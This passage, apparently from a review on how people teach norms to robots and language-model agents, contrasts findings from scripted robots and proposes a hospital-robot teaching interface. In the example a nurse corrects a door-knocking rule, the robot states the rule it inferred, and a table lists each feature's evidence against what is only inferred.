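These agents also differ from the scripted robots that provide most of the evidence on teaching norms. Chi and Malle's robot began with many mistakes and improved steadily. An agent built on a language model may knock on the first day and then break an unusual local rule in the third week. If people instruct mainly when they see frequent mistakes, they would start by saying "good" and seldom switch to instruction, even though "no" explains very little about a rule no outsider could guess. They also might not forgive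 the mistake as they would a beginner's, since Aliasghari found that even a small error can reduce people's trust in a robot that is improving. A single spoken rule may also change the agent's behaviour at once and in many places, so its teacher would see sudden jumps instead of gradual progress. We don't yet know whether people would still adjust their teaching in the same way. The results from scripted robots seem most likely to apply to local norms, which the agent has to learn from scratch.

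### A proposed interface for the hospital robot

The design proposed below combines features that researchers tested separately, mostly on other tasks, with some that nobody in these studies tested.

At 9 p.m. the robot reaches Ms. Jones's closed door with her medication. The nurse's tablet reads "Enter room 12 now". The robot hasn't entered this room before, so it waits for an answer. The nurse can press "good", "nearly", "no" or "not now", or she can speak. She says "Knock and wait", and taps "closed door" and "patient's room" on the list of what the robot has detected. The robot knocks and waits for Ms. Jones to answer.

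After the delivery, the tablet displays the rule the robot has inferred: "Knock and wait at every patient's closed door, at any hour. Required, expected or suggested?" The nurse chooses "required" and adds "except in an emergency". The robot stores her name with the rule. If the night nurse objects to the noise, it can then show both nurses the disagreement instead of averaging their answers. The robot knocks at the next closed door without asking her first. If she says nothing, it carries on but doesn't count her silence as praise.

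| Proposed feature | Evidence behind it | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan before the robot acts | Senft and colleagues' teacher could stop or replace proposals; Sophie's gaze drew guidance to uncertain moments | That nurses will judge a plan well when it is the first thing they see |
| Buttons for evaluation, speech for instructions and rules | Most of Chi and Malle's participants used both methods; guidance helped Sophie learn; Christie and colleagues' robot learned from free corrections | That a robot learns norms better from this mixture |
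| Three grades, with a follow-up question after "nearly" | People differ in how they give partial credit | That three grades are enough |
| "Not now" | The tutor's teacher refused proposals she considered valid | That a separate button would prevent this |
| Tapping what was relevant | The tutoring robot learned this way | That nurses will tap the right things |
| Stated rule with a choice of force | People recognise norms better than they recall them, and agree fairly well on the order of Malle's terms | That nurses will read the rule and correct it |
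| Questions only when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds that of an interruption | Too many proposals overloaded the tutor's teacher | The costs, and the robot's estimate of its own errors |
| Silence permits routine actions but doesn't count as praise | Trainers differ in what their silence means | Which actions are routine |
| Short introduction to how the robot learns | An explanation helped Cakmak and Thomaz's teachers | That it helps with norms, and for how long |

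If the hospital could afford only one of these features, the stated rule would probably be the best choice. A robot that misunderstands one correction can make the same mistake at every door on the ward, and the nurse might need days to notice the pattern by watching it. If the robot states its rule in one sentence, she can read it in a few seconds and only has to recognise that it is wrong.
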